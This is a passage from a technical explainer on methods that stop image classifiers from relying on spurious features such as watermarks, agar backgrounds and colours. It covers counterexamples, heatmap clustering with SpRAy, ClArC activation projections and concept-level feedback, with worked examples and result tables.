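After the correction, the hyperspectral network's heatmaps highlighted only the leaf and often picked out the disease spots. This is weak evidence on its own, because the researchers had chosen the penalty's strength by inspecting the heatmaps. They had no images without the agar clue, so they made some by replacing the background of the test images with a uniform value in each band. The table gives the balanced accuracy.

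| Test images | Labels only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Original background | 99% | 95% |
| Background replaced by the average background | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced by the average of whole images | 50% | 82% |

The original test images contain the same clue as the training images, so the drop from 99% to 95% was to be expected. When the background was replaced with the whole-image average, the uncorrected network did no better than guessing, while the corrected one still scored 82%. That is a large improvement, but a network that ignored the background would have stayed at 95%. The corrected network either still used the agar to some extent or did worse because the painted images were unlike its training images. Only a test on infected and healthy leaves photographed without agar could show which explanation is right.

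The correction failed on the colour images. Schramowski and colleagues tried penalties from 0.1 to 1,000, but none made the second network ignore the background in every training run. A network taught to ignore the agar still needs evidence of disease from the leaf, and the colour images may have contained too little. The hyperspectral network mostly used wavelengths outside the visible range, which colour images don't record.

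### Explanatory interactive learning

The physiologist gave her verdict once, and the researchers simulated the rest of the exchange. In the full procedure, which Teso and Kersting (2018) named *explanatory interactive learning* in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, a teacher and a program take turns. The procedure extends active learning, which saves labelling effort by having a person label only the images that a program selects as likely to be most informative. In ordinary active learning, the person sees only the image and cannot tell what the model has learned so far.

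Teso and Kersting add two things to each request: the model's prediction and an explanation of it. Their explanations come from LIME, applied to patches of the image. The teacher can correct the prediction or the explanation, and the program retrains the model before it selects the next image. There are three possible outcomes:

- The answer is wrong. The teacher supplies the right label and need not comment on the explanation.
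- The answer is right for the wrong reason. The teacher marks the patches that the explanation presents as relevant but that are not.
- The answer is right for the right reason. The teacher has nothing to correct, and the image joins the training set with its label.

Ordinary active learning has no way to address the second outcome, because the label is already correct. A shortcut produces this outcome on most training images.

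The teacher only has to respond to mistakes the model makes, which is much less work than drawing a mask for every image. However, early explanations can be arbitrarily bad because the model has learned very little, and they may draw the teacher's attention to the wrong parts of the image. Teso and Kersting therefore suggest hiding the explanations for the first few rounds.

### Correction by counterexample

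The right-reasons loss can process the teacher's marks, but it requires a model with gradients. Teso and Kersting wanted a method for any classifier and put the correction into the training data instead. They called it CAIPI, after the caipirinha, a cocktail made with limes. For each patch that the teacher rejects, the program does the following:

1. It copies the image.
2. It replaces the rejected patch in the copy with random content, with some other value, or with the same patch from another training image of that class.
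3. It gives the copy the label of the original.
4. It repeats this a chosen number of times, adds the copies to the training set and retrains the model.

The copies are called *counterexamples*. A counterexample alters something in the image that should not affect the prediction, whereas a counterfactual alters the image until the prediction changes.

In the worked example for the right-reasons loss, the model with weights (0.5, 3) relied on the watermark and the model with weights (3.5, 0) ignored it, yet both had a cross-entropy of 0.030 on the image (1, 1). A counterexample keeps the causal feature and changes the watermark, giving (1, −1) with the same label. On this image, the first model has a score of −2.5, a probability of 0.076 for the right class and a cross-entropy of 2.58, while the second model still has a cross-entropy of 0.030. Training with the counterexample therefore favours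 the second model without an extra term in the loss.

Teso and Kersting give a more general argument for linear classifiers. Take two counterexamples that differ only in the watermark, which has the value $a$ in one and $b$ in the other. If both must receive the same score, then

$$w_2\,(a-b)=0$$

and the weight $w_2$ on the watermark has to be zero. Training requires only that both copies land on the correct side of the boundary, so in practice this condition holds approximately. A model with weights (3, 0.5) classifies both copies correctly and still uses the watermark a little.

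### When the replacement becomes a new shortcut

The replacement can itself reveal the class. Suppose a training set has 100 photographs of horses, 90 of them with a source tag in the corner, and 100 of dogs, all with a plain corner. The teacher rejects the tag wherever it appears, and the program makes one copy of each tagged photograph with random noise in place of the tag. Noise now appears only in pictures of horses. The last column of the table shows how many training images a classifier could get right using only the corner.

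| Copies added | Horses: tag, plain, noise | Dogs: tag, plain, noise | Right from the corner alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90, 10, 0 | 0, 100, 0 | 190 of 200 (95%) |
| Tagged horses with noise | 90, 10, 90 | 0, 100, 0 | 280 of 290 (97%) |
| All images with noise | 90, 10, 100 | 0, 100, 100 | 290 of 400 (73%) |
| Tagged horses with a plain corner | 90, 100, 0 | 0, 100, 0 | 190 of 290 (66%) |
| The same, plus 90 dogs with a tag | 90, 100, 0 | 90, 100, 0 | 190 of 380 (50%) |

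Noise on the tagged horses alone makes the shortcut slightly more accurate. Plain corners work much better, although a visible seam around the pasted patch could become a clue in the same way. Even with plain corners, every tagged image in the training set shows a horse, so the classifier may keep treating a tag as extra evidence of a horse. Only the method in the last row removes the correlation completely, and it requires copies of images that the teacher never rejected. Schramowski and colleagues mention adding a known artefact to images of other classes as an alternative to counterexamples.

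Taking the patch from another image of the same class is the riskiest choice here, because nine times in ten a patch from another horse photograph would contain another tag.

The best-known test of the method avoided these problems. Teso and Kersting added the squares from Decoy MNIST to Fashion-MNIST, which has 70,000 pictures of clothing in ten classes. Training on labels alone gave a test accuracy of 48%. Adding one counterexample per training image, with a random shade in the square, raised this to 82%. Adding three or five raised it to 85%, the same as Schramowski and colleagues report for the gradient penalty. Every class had squares and every image had counterexamples, so random shades were equally common in all classes. But the simulated teacher corrected every training image, which no human teacher would do.

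### Counterexamples compared with a gradient penalty

Counterexamples work with classifiers that have no usable gradients, such as decision trees, and need no change to the training program. However, adding five copies of every image makes the training set six times as large, and the program has to store and train on all of them. Teso and colleagues give this as a reason to use the gradient penalty with neural networks, since the penalty needs no extra storage and shortens training for larger models.

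Random copies also have the weakness that Heo and colleagues found in perturbing large regions. The agar background has so many pixels and wavelengths that a few random versions of it would miss most of the clues the classifier could use.

The method can be applied to any model, but its effect depends on the model. Teso and Kersting also tested it on support vector machines, a type of linear classifier, using the 5-by-5-pixel images in which two rules fit all the labels. The counterexamples had little effect on the standard version, because it spreads its weight over many inputs and could represent both rules at once. A version that favours solutions with few non-zero weights moved clearly towards whichever rule the simulated teacher's feedback supported.

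### Later tests on scans and photographs

Slany, Ott and colleagues (2022), in *CAIPI in Practice*, built an interface for doctors that displays a scan with the prediction and, on request, the LIME explanation. The doctor clicks to indicate whether the prediction and the explanation are correct, and can then mark the correct region. The researchers also changed the procedure so that the teacher corrects the explanation when the prediction is wrong, too. Their counterexamples keep only the relevant region, which the program resizes, rotates and moves.

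They tested the method on telling chest from abdominal CT scans. The program started with 100 labelled images and requested 100 more, one at a time. The best accuracy was 96.8% with no counterexamples, and 97.5%, 96.9% and 97.5% with one, three and five per correction. The explanations did not clearly improve either. The same small network reached 94.7% when trained on 14,000 images.

Slany and colleagues conclude that the method reduces labelling effort by about 80%. The explanation corrections can hardly be responsible for this, because the network did almost as well without them. The scans had no known shortcut, so there was little for a correction to improve. The researchers say that future tests need harder tasks. They also say that the counterexamples looked fundamentally different from the test scans, in which the body is roughly centred.

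Slany's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (2025), examines why counterexamples sometimes fail to help. Slany showed mathematically that in random forests, which combine many decision trees, counterexamples make the decision boundary more likely to change, but the change may be for the worse. In simulations, a filter could separate helpful from harmful counterexamples by checking whether the original image was typical of the dataset and making no copies of outliers. Slany also got better results in image classification when a generative model produced more plausible copies. A few corrections may also carry too little weight in a large training set to affect later predictions. Slany's remedy for this is designed for tabular data, and a version for images has yet to be developed.

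A recent comparison used a task with more obvious scope for shortcuts. Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, trained networks on 1,830 images to label the person in a photograph as male or female. Instead of a teacher, the program used stored outlines of the people, and it made counterexamples by distorting the colours outside each outline. In each round it corrected five images, either ones the network was uncertain about or ones it got right with high confidence. The overlap in the table measures how closely the Grad-CAM heatmap matches the outline, where 1 is a perfect match.

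| Training | Images corrected | Copies per image | Overlap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | none | – | 0.32 | 74.6% |
| Counterexamples | uncertain | 1 | 0.34 | 75.4% |
| Counterexamples | uncertain | 5 | 0.23 | 71.2% |
| Counterexamples | confident | 1 | 0.38 | 72.9% |
| Counterexamples | confident | 5 | 0.50 | 66.1% |
| Gradient penalty | confident | – | 0.33 | 71.1% |
| Both | confident | 1 | 0.49 | 73.3% |

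Satriani and colleagues found that it was usually better to show the teacher images the network classified confidently, although the usual advice in active learning is to choose uncertain ones. A network is likely to be most confident where the spurious feature is present, so a program that selects only uncertain images may rarely show the teacher the cases that need correcting.

More copies improved the overlap for images the network classified confidently and worsened it for those it was unsure about. The best overlap came with one of the lowest accuracies. Because the test photographs came from the same collection as the training ones, accuracy may have fallen either because the network gave up a shortcut or because the distorted images harmed it. The only gain in accuracy from counterexamples alone was 0.8 percentage points, or about two of the 257 test images. Because the outlines include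 clothing, the correction couldn't discourage the network from judging by clothes, which is probably the easiest stereotype to learn from such pictures.

### What the trust studies measured

Teso and Kersting expected people to trust a model more if they could see the reasons for its predictions, and tested this with a questionnaire. They told 17 students from an introductory deep learning course that a black-and-white image of 3 by 3 pixels was positive if its two top corners were white. The students then watched three sessions in which an AI system supposedly learned this rule over five rounds. The sessions had the same images and predictions, which were wrong in the first three rounds and right in the last two. They differed only in the explanations, which highlighted the two pixels that supposedly mattered most. The table gives the number of students who answered yes.

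| Session | It learned to classify correctly | It learned the correct rule | I would like to check ten more images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 11 | 6 | 14 |
| Explanations settle on the correct rule | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Explanations never do | 5 | 2 | 7 |

After seeing wrong explanations, most students believed that the system was classifying incorrectly, although its predictions were the same as before. Because the study had only 17 people, and all of them saw every session, the smaller differences are weak evidence.

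Schramowski and colleagues tested the same idea with 106 people recruited through Facebook and a computer science student forum. Each participant saw only one of three versions, each with 30 images, and the simulated system's accuracy rose from 50% on the first ten images to 100% on the last ten. In the three versions, 33 people saw no explanations, 36 saw explanations that settled on the correct rule, and 37 saw explanations that settled on a wrong rule. Participants rated their trust on five-point scales.

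Trust that the system had learned the correct rule rose with accuracy in the first two groups but did not rise significantly in the third. In the full questionnaire at the end, the group shown wrong explanations trusted the system less than the other two groups did. Correct explanations did not significantly increase trust compared with no explanations. In this study, explanations therefore mainly led people to place less trust in a system that had learned the wrong rule.

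Trust is weak evidence that a model is correct. People without explanations saw the same predictions as those who saw the wrong rule, so their trust would have risen in the same way whichever rule the system had learned. The participants with explanations could judge them because the experimenters had drawn the explanations and told participants the right answer. A real heatmap can mislead, as the control experiment by Viviano and colleagues showed. No one in either study corrected an explanation, so the results don't show whether giving feedback makes people trust a model more, or whether that trust would be deserved.

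## Sorting heatmaps into clusters and removing what they reveal

The plant physiologist could correct every image with one verdict because the agar was always in the background. A spurious feature that appears in only some images of a class is harder to correct because someone has to find those images first. For example, in PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers, about a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag at the bottom, usually in the left corner.

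*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises local patterns in an image and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The two had almost the same average precision on horses (a measure of how well a classifier ranks pictures of a class above all others), 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier. But their heatmaps showed that the network used the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier relied mainly on the tag. When the researchers erased the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, it classified the car as a horse.

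People first noticed the tag by looking at heatmaps one at a time, which is impractical for a large collection. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar heatmaps so that a person can judge a whole group at once.

### From heatmaps to clusters

The analysis examines one class at a time:

1. A program computes a heatmap for every image of the class.
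2. It shrinks each heatmap to a grid of 20 by 20 values.
3. It builds a similarity graph by linking each heatmap to the few that resemble it most. For $n$ images, Lapuschkin and colleagues used $\log n$ neighbours.
4. It converts the graph into a spectral embedding, which gives each heatmap a short list of coordinates.
5. It groups heatmaps with similar coordinates into clusters.
6. A person looks at examples from each cluster and decides which clusters show a shortcut.

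For the first step, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation. This method passes the classifier's score for the class backwards through the layers, dividing it at each unit among the inputs in proportion to their contributions. The pixel scores therefore add up to the classifier's output. For the linear model with weights (0.5, 3) and input (1, 1), the causal feature would receive 0.5 of the total 3.5 and the watermark would receive 3.

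The fourth step uses a matrix called the graph Laplacian:

$$L = D - W$$

Here $W$ has a 1 wherever two heatmaps are linked and a 0 elsewhere, and the diagonal matrix $D$ holds each heatmap's number of links. An eigenvector of $L$ is a list of numbers that multiplication by $L$ only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups of heatmaps with no links between them.

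Suppose two of four heatmaps highlight a horse and the other two highlight a tag, with one link inside each pair. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the two zeros mean there are two separate groups. Real groups usually have some connection. With a weak link of 0.1 between the pairs, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105, and the large jump after the second one still indicates two clusters. The eigenvector for 0.095 is roughly (1, 0.9, −0.9, −1). Its entries serve as coordinates for the four heatmaps, and their signs separate the horses from the tags.

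SpRAy found that the Fisher vector classifier recognised horses in four ways. The heatmaps in one cluster highlighted horses and riders, and those in another highlighted wooden hurdles and other parts of a showjumping course. The remaining two clusters both highlighted the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. When the researchers clustered the photographs or the neural network's heatmaps instead, they found only one dense group. The four clusters therefore came from how the Fisher vector classifier decided, not just from how the pictures looked.

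SpRAy also revealed a shortcut in the neural network that people had missed when inspecting heatmaps from all 20 classes. The network needed square images, so the researchers had padded each photograph by repeating its border pixels. For aeroplanes, this usually added strips of plain blue sky, which the network had learned to use as evidence of an aeroplane.

### Choosing which clusters to inspect

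ImageNet has 1,000 classes, too many for a person to inspect cluster by cluster. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) ranked the classes by a separability score, which is high when the clusters are compact and far apart, and checked 103 of them by hand. Among the 20 highest-scoring classes, the score was a good indicator of a possible shortcut. Among the 20 lowest-scoring classes and 63 random ones, it was hardly better than chance, and a low score did not guarantee that a class was free of shortcuts.

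The clusters revealed a watermark on pictures of garbage trucks, a grey border around mountain bikes and mannequin heads above stoles. Many laptop pictures showed the same computer from the same angle, with different designs on the lid. For swimming trunks, the two most distinct clusters contained good pictures of trunks, and only the third showed the shortcut, men's upper bodies. A program can find unusual clusters, but a person still has to decide whether the evidence in them is legitimate.

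Anders and colleagues also tested whether they could find a spurious feature from a network's internal activity, without heatmaps. They put a small grey patch on a quarter of the aeroplane pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, then trained a network on the collection and searched its activity for outliers. The search detected the patched pictures barely better than chance. It worked perfectly in a second test, in which the researchers patched pictures of other objects and falsely labelled them as aeroplanes. A patched picture of a real aeroplane is harder to detect because it also contains the usual features of an aeroplane.

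### From a cluster to a direction

Once a person has named a cluster, the developers have one set of images with the spurious feature and another without it. At any layer, the network represents each image as a list of activations, or a point in a space with many dimensions. A linear classifier can learn to separate the two sets of points, and its weights give a direction that represents the feature, called a *concept activation vector*. Unlike a mask, this vector requires only a yes-or-no label for each image, and it can represent a feature that has no fixed location.

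Anders and colleagues proposed two corrections based on this vector, called Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC). The augmentive version, A-ClArC, adds the feature to the activations of a random share of images from every class while training continues. This has the same effect as pasting source tags onto the dogs as well as the horses, but nobody has to edit the pictures. The layers up to the chosen one stay fixed during training, because the vector would no longer represent the feature if they changed.

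The projective version, P-ClArC, requires no further training. It inserts a step into the finished network that moves every image to the same position along the direction:

$$h(x) = (I - vv^\top)x + vv^\top z = x - v\,\big(v^\top(x-z)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations, $v$ is the concept activation vector scaled to length 1, and $z$ is the average of the images without the feature. Everything perpendicular to $v$ stays the same. A-ClArC can use the same formula with the average of the images *with* the feature as $z$.

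### The projection in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has only two activations, the first for the causal feature and the second for the tag. An image of a tagged horse has activations (2, 5), and the average untagged image has (0.5, 1), so the difference is (1.5, 4).

The correct direction for the tag is (0, 1). The distance along it is 0 × 1.5 + 1 × 4 = 4, and the projection gives

$$(2, 5) - 4\,(0, 1) = (2, 1)$$

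The tag now has the value of an average untagged image, and the causal feature is still 2.

Now suppose that the person has named a cluster in which the images differ from the others by 4 in the tag and also by 3 in the causal feature. The line between the two averages runs along (3, 4), which becomes (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length 1. The distance along this direction is 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.1, so the result is

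$$(2, 5) - 4.1\,(0.6, 0.8) = (-0.46, 1.72)$$

The causal value has fallen from 2 to −0.46, below that of the average untagged image, which stays at 0.5. Some of the tag also remains, since its value is 1.72 instead of 1. Even an untagged horse at (2, 1) moves to (1.46, 0.28), although it had nothing to correct. A mislabelled cluster can therefore remove evidence that the classifier needs.

This happened with real photographs too. One ImageNet cluster contained pictures with rounded corners that all showed the same person in the same blue stole, so no direction computed from them could separate the corners from the stole. When Anders and colleagues applied the projection at a late layer, the network relied less on the stole and more on the corners. In a test on digits with a spurious colour, they projected out random directions, and accuracy fell sharply every time.

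### Tests on digits, skin lesions and faces

For the digits, the researchers trained ten networks, each with a fifth of the images in a different class coloured. All the networks reached about 99% accuracy on a test set with the same proportion of coloured images. When every test image was coloured, some fell to about 10%, which means they gave the same answer for almost every digit. After A-ClArC, all of them performed nearly as well on the coloured images as on the ordinary ones.

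On ImageNet, the benefit depended on how much the network had used the feature. Pasting a jigsaw puzzle's interlocking pattern onto every test image made accuracy collapse, and A-ClArC brought it back to about 50%. The watermark from the garbage trucks had hardly affected the network, so the correction had little to improve.

Anders and colleagues tested P-ClArC on photographs of skin lesions, in which coloured plasters appear only beside benign moles. Editing plasters into thousands of photographs would have been difficult, so they added the concept activation vector to the activations instead. The table gives the average probability that the network assigned to the true class and to the benign mole class, with the vector taken from the fourth layer. The two columns can add up to more than 1 because the true class of many images is benign mole.

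| Activations | True class | Benign mole |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| Plaster direction added | 0.30 | 0.94 |
| Added, then projected out | 0.96 | 0.52 |

The test behind this seemingly almost perfect recovery is partly circular. Projecting along a direction removes whatever someone has added along it, even if the direction is unrelated to plasters. At the input layer, the projection raised the probability of the true class from 0.38 to 0.83 even though the vector did not represent the plasters properly.

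Anders and colleagues recognised this problem and also checked the heatmaps, which showed that the direction from the fourth layer partly represented the mole itself, so the projection sometimes removed real evidence. The direction from the tenth layer picked out the plasters much more precisely. In general, simple features with a fixed position were easier to remove at early layers, while features that vary in shape and position, such as mannequin heads, were easier to remove at later layers.

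The third test used a network that classified faces as male or female with 94.0% accuracy, partly by detecting shirt collars. The correction was meant to make the classifier fairer to women. Few women in the photographs wore collars, so the researchers computed the collar direction from pictures of men alone. The correction worked less well on women, and the corrected network sometimes treated long hair or a pearl necklace as a collar. With the projection at the tenth layer, the correction fixed 3.1% of the errors on women but introduced errors for 0.9% of the women who had been classified correctly. Because the network had been right about most women, the correction added more errors than it removed.

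### Correct labels can still give a wrong direction

The direction can be wrong even when every image has the right label. A linear classifier finds the direction that best separates two groups, which may differ from the change that the feature causes. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) attributes this to distractors, which are signals that help the classifier separate the groups but are unrelated to the concept.

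For example, suppose the second activation responds to both the tag and the horse. Two untagged images have activations (1, 1) and (3, 3). A tag adds 2 to the second activation, so the tagged versions have (1, 3) and (3, 5). The true direction of the tag is (0, 1). A support vector machine, which separates two groups by the widest possible gap, instead finds the diagonal direction (−0.71, 0.71), because subtracting the first activation from the second cancels out the differences between the horses. This direction separates tagged from untagged images very well, but projecting along it would change the causal feature.

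The alternative is to measure how the activations vary with the label:

$$v \propto \sum_{x} \big(a(x) - \bar{a}\big)\big(t_x - \bar{t}\big)$$

Here $a(x)$ are the activations of image $x$, $t_x$ is 1 if the image has the tag and 0 otherwise, and the bars denote averages. For the four images above, the sum is (0, 2), which points in the true direction. With yes-or-no labels, the formula always gives the direction from the average untagged image to the average tagged one, so it can't repair a cluster whose images also differ in the causal feature.

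Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, measured the difference on real networks. They inserted a spurious feature into clean images, recorded how the activations moved, and scored how closely each candidate direction matched this movement, with 100% meaning a perfect match. In a VGG-16, a common image network, the directions from the formula matched the average movement by over 90%, and those from support vector machines and similar classifiers by less than 60%. Heatmaps did not reliably show which directions matched poorly, because for the inserted features all the directions highlighted the right parts of the image.

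### Penalising sensitivity to the direction

Dreyer and colleagues also proposed a third correction, Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC). It applies the idea of the right-reasons loss to a direction inside the network instead of to marked pixels:

$$L_{RR}(x) = \big(\nabla_a f(a(x)) \cdot v\big)^2$$

Here $\nabla_a f$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the activations, and multiplying it by $v$ gives the change in the output for a small step along the spurious feature's direction. Training continues with this penalty added to the ordinary loss, while the layers that produce the activations stay fixed.

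A wrong direction is harmful here too. For a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights. With the correct direction (0, 1), the model with weights (3.5, 0) has a penalty of 0, as it should. With the wrong direction (0.6, 0.8), its penalty is 4.41, while a model with weights (4, −3) has a penalty of 0 even though it depends heavily on the tag.

Developers can apply RR-ClArC's penalty to a single class. In one experiment, researchers added a timestamp to pictures of tench, a freshwater fish. A-ClArC and P-ClArC made the network ignore timestamps for every class, which reduced its accuracy on classes such as digital clocks. RR-ClArC could stop the network from using the timestamp as evidence for tench without affecting the digital clock class.

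The main comparison used four datasets. Three had an inserted feature: extra brightness in hand X-rays, a nearly invisible message hidden in the pixel values of skin photographs, and the timestamp. The fourth contained celebrity portraits in which people with visible collars rarely had blond hair. The table gives the percentage accuracy of one network, EfficientNet-B0, first on clean test images and then on images with the spurious feature.

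| Training | Hand X-rays | Skin lesions | ImageNet | Hair colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 78.2 / 44.3 | 84.2 / 62.9 | 73.9 / 53.2 | 96.6 / 58.3 |
| Pixel gradient penalty | 78.4 / 49.6 | 83.1 / 68.7 | 73.9 / 59.1 | 95.4 / 75.6 |
| P-ClArC | 65.2 / 35.1 | 19.7 / 29.6 | 74.1 / 54.6 | 96.8 / 55.0 |
| A-ClArC | 78.0 / 54.2 | 77.7 / 72.8 | 71.4 / 69.9 | 96.7 / 60.6 |
| RR-ClArC | 77.6 / 70.3 | 78.7 / 75.6 | 73.9 / 70.8 | 92.0 / 77.6 |

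RR-ClArC did best on the images with the spurious feature in every dataset, though it lost about five percentage points on clean skin lesions and on clean hair-colour images. The feature may share its direction with useful evidence, so that the penalty suppresses both. The pixel penalty helped little on the hand X-rays because brightness affects the whole image, so the mask had to cover everything. The pixel penalty also increased the training time of a VGG-16 by about 73%, compared with 20% for RR-ClArC.

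P-ClArC made the skin-lesion classifier almost useless, but on hand X-rays with a VGG-16 it was almost as good as RR-ClArC, scoring 77.4% against 77.7% on the brightened images. All three ClArC methods used the better formula for the direction, so the formula can't explain P-ClArC's poor result on skin lesions. More likely, the later layers could not adapt to the altered activations because they had not been trained on them.

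These results provide little evidence of how well the whole procedure would work in practice. The experimenters had inserted three of the four features themselves and knew which images contained them, so nobody had to find a cluster.

### Correcting only the affected images

The projection normally alters every image, including those without the spurious feature. *Reactive Model Correction* (2024) proposes applying it only when an image meets a condition, such as a heatmap showing that the feature contributed to the prediction. The network first processes the image as usual and, if the condition holds, repeats the later part of the calculation with the correction for that feature.

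In the two-dimensional example with the wrong direction, the untagged horse would stay at (2, 1) instead of moving to (1.46, 0.28), but the tagged horse would still end up at (−0.46, 1.72). Reactive correction therefore limits the damage to images with the spurious feature but does not fix the direction. It also needs a reliable test for that feature, because an image receives no correction if the test misses the feature.

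### What the clusters miss

Heatmaps can miss a dependence on brightness, colour or size, so SpRAy may put images with and without such a feature in the same cluster. In the experiment with coloured digits, Anders and colleagues kept the heatmap values for red, green and blue separate, which should have made the colour easier to detect. Even so, the clusters for the digit 8 did not reveal the network's tendency to confuse coloured digits with the class that had the colour in training. Clustering heatmaps from deeper layers helps with some complex features, and a program can also cluster counterfactuals. The corrections can handle such features if someone has labelled the images by another method, as the X-ray results show.

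The clustering can also miss very rare groups. In a class of 100 images with two exceptions, the rule of $\log n$ neighbours links each image to about five others. Each exception is therefore linked to at least four ordinary images, and the two can't form a separate cluster. When 98% of a class has the spurious feature, the shortcut is also the classifier's normal way of deciding, so it may appear as one large, unremarkable cluster. Delzer and Bender compared corrections based on true labels with corrections based on labels from SpRAy. They report that SpRAy works poorly with complex features and severe imbalance, but they know of no broadly suitable alternative except labelling the images by hand.

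## Rejecting concepts and prototypes instead of pixels

A heatmap can highlight the right object even when the classifier uses the wrong property of it. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, give an example from ColorMNIST, a dataset of coloured digits. Masks cannot stop a classifier from relying on colour there, because colour and shape occupy the same pixels. Their network classified all the training images correctly but only 23% of the test images, in which the colours no longer matched the digits. When it mistook a 0 for a 9 because the 0 had the colour of the training 9s, the heatmap highlighted the 0.

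The teacher wants to tell the network to ignore colour, but this can only work if the network's internal representation separates colour from shape.

### A table of objects

Stammer and colleagues built such a classifier from two modules. The first turns an image into a table with one row per object and columns for its size, shape, colour, material and position. The second predicts the class from the table alone. To explain a prediction, a program scores how much each table entry contributed to it, so the explanation can identify a cube's grey colour rather than the region where the cube stands.

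They tested the classifier on CLEVR-Hans, a dataset they made from computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. The smaller version, CLEVR-Hans3, has three classes:

- Class 1 scenes contain a large cube and a large cylinder. In training, the large cube is always grey.
- Class 2 scenes contain a small sphere and a small metal cube. In training, the small sphere is always metal.
- Class 3 scenes contain a large blue sphere and a small yellow one, with no spurious feature.

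The validation images have the same spurious features as the training images. In the test images, the large cube can be any colour and the small sphere can be rubber.

Part of the table for a class 1 scene might look like this, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no":

| Object | Large | Cube | Cylinder | Grey | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

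If the teacher's rule is "colour does not matter", a program marks every entry in the last two columns as irrelevant. Training then applies the gradient penalty of the right-reasons loss to the marked table entries instead of to marked pixels. The teacher can also say what *does* matter, for example "a large cube and a large cylinder". The program then gives each relevant entry a target of 1 and every other entry a target of 0, and the penalty is the squared difference between each entry's target and its score in the explanation.

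One rule can apply to a single image, a class or the whole dataset, which takes the teacher far less work than drawing masks. But the teacher has to choose the right scope, because a rule such as "colour does not matter" is correct for class 1 but would stop the classifier from using the colour that defines class 3.

### Visual and conceptual feedback compared

For comparison, Stammer and colleagues trained an ordinary convolutional network and corrected it with masks of the relevant objects. The classifier with the object table received the full class rules as feedback. The table below gives the accuracies in per cent. CLEVR-Hans7 is a larger version with seven classes, four of which have a spurious feature.

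| Training | CLEVR-Hans3, validation | CLEVR-Hans3, test | CLEVR-Hans7, validation | CLEVR-Hans7, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, labels only | 99.6 | 70.3 | 96.1 | 84.5 |
| Convolutional network, masks | 99.7 | 70.8 | 96.1 | 89.3 |
| Object table, labels only | 98.6 | 81.7 | 96.9 | 91.0 |
| Object table, class rules | 100.0 | 91.3 | 98.8 | 95.0 |

On CLEVR-Hans3, the masks moved the heatmaps onto the right objects but barely improved test accuracy, as one would expect when the problem is the cube's colour. Conceptual feedback added almost ten percentage points. However, more than half of the gap between the first and last rows comes from switching to the object table, before any feedback. The classifier that uses this table also had a training advantage because its first module had already learned to recognise objects from labelled scenes.

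The results on the larger dataset are less favourable to the argument for concepts. The masks gained 4.8 points and the rules 4.0, although the object table still gave the higher accuracy. Stammer and colleagues suggest that the shortcut was weaker in this version because large grey cubes also appear in images of the other classes, so grey is less predictive of class 1.

The class rules are generous feedback, since a teacher who can state them in full could almost write the classifier by hand. A more realistic test used one negative rule for the whole dataset, "grey does not matter". Accuracy on class 1 rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. Each class has 750 test images, so average accuracy on the other two classes must have fallen from about 96% to about 83%. Perhaps the corrected classifier assigned some of their images to class 1.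 Results varied widely across the five training runs, but a rule that is true of every class can evidently still reduce accuracy on some of them.

All this feedback came from a program that knew the right answers. The method also requires a first module that recognises every property the teacher may want to mention. This is feasible for coloured blocks, but a table of everything that might matter in a chest X-ray would be much harder to produce. When the researchers replaced the module's output for the blocks with the true table of properties, the corrected classifier made almost no mistakes.

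### Prototypes to forget or keep

A part-prototype network (ProtoPNet) doesn't need a list of properties in advance, because it collects its own examples of what to look for. It divides an image into a coarse grid and describes each region by a list of numbers. A *prototype* is a list of the same length, and training adjusts it until it resembles a part that recurs in images of one class, such as a bird's head or wing. The network compares each prototype $\mathbf{p}$ with each region $\mathbf{q}$:

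$$\text{act}(\mathbf{p},\mathbf{q}) = \log\frac{\lVert\mathbf{p}-\mathbf{q}\rVert^2+1}{\lVert\mathbf{p}-\mathbf{q}\rVert^2+\epsilon}$$

This activation is higher when the match is closer. With a tiny $\epsilon$, a squared distance of 0.1 gives an activation of 2.40 and a squared distance of 4 gives 0.22. The network keeps each prototype's highest activation anywhere in the image and scores each class with a weighted sum of these values.

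If the network has learned a shortcut, one of the prototypes may be a patch of sky or a label on an X-ray. Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, let a teacher reject it. Their method, ProtoPDebug, works in rounds:

1. For each prototype, a program shows the teacher the training images that activate it most, with the matching region highlighted.
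2. The teacher says whether the region is a spurious feature or, optionally, whether it is especially good evidence.
3. The program cuts out the region and adds it to a set of patches to forget, $\mathcal{F}_y$, or to keep, $\mathcal{V}_y$. The teacher can forbid a patch for one class $y$ or for all of them.
4. The network trains further with two extra loss terms, and the next round begins. The procedure ends when the teacher finds no more spurious features.

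For $v$ classes, with $\mathcal{P}^y$ as the prototypes of class $y$, the extra terms are

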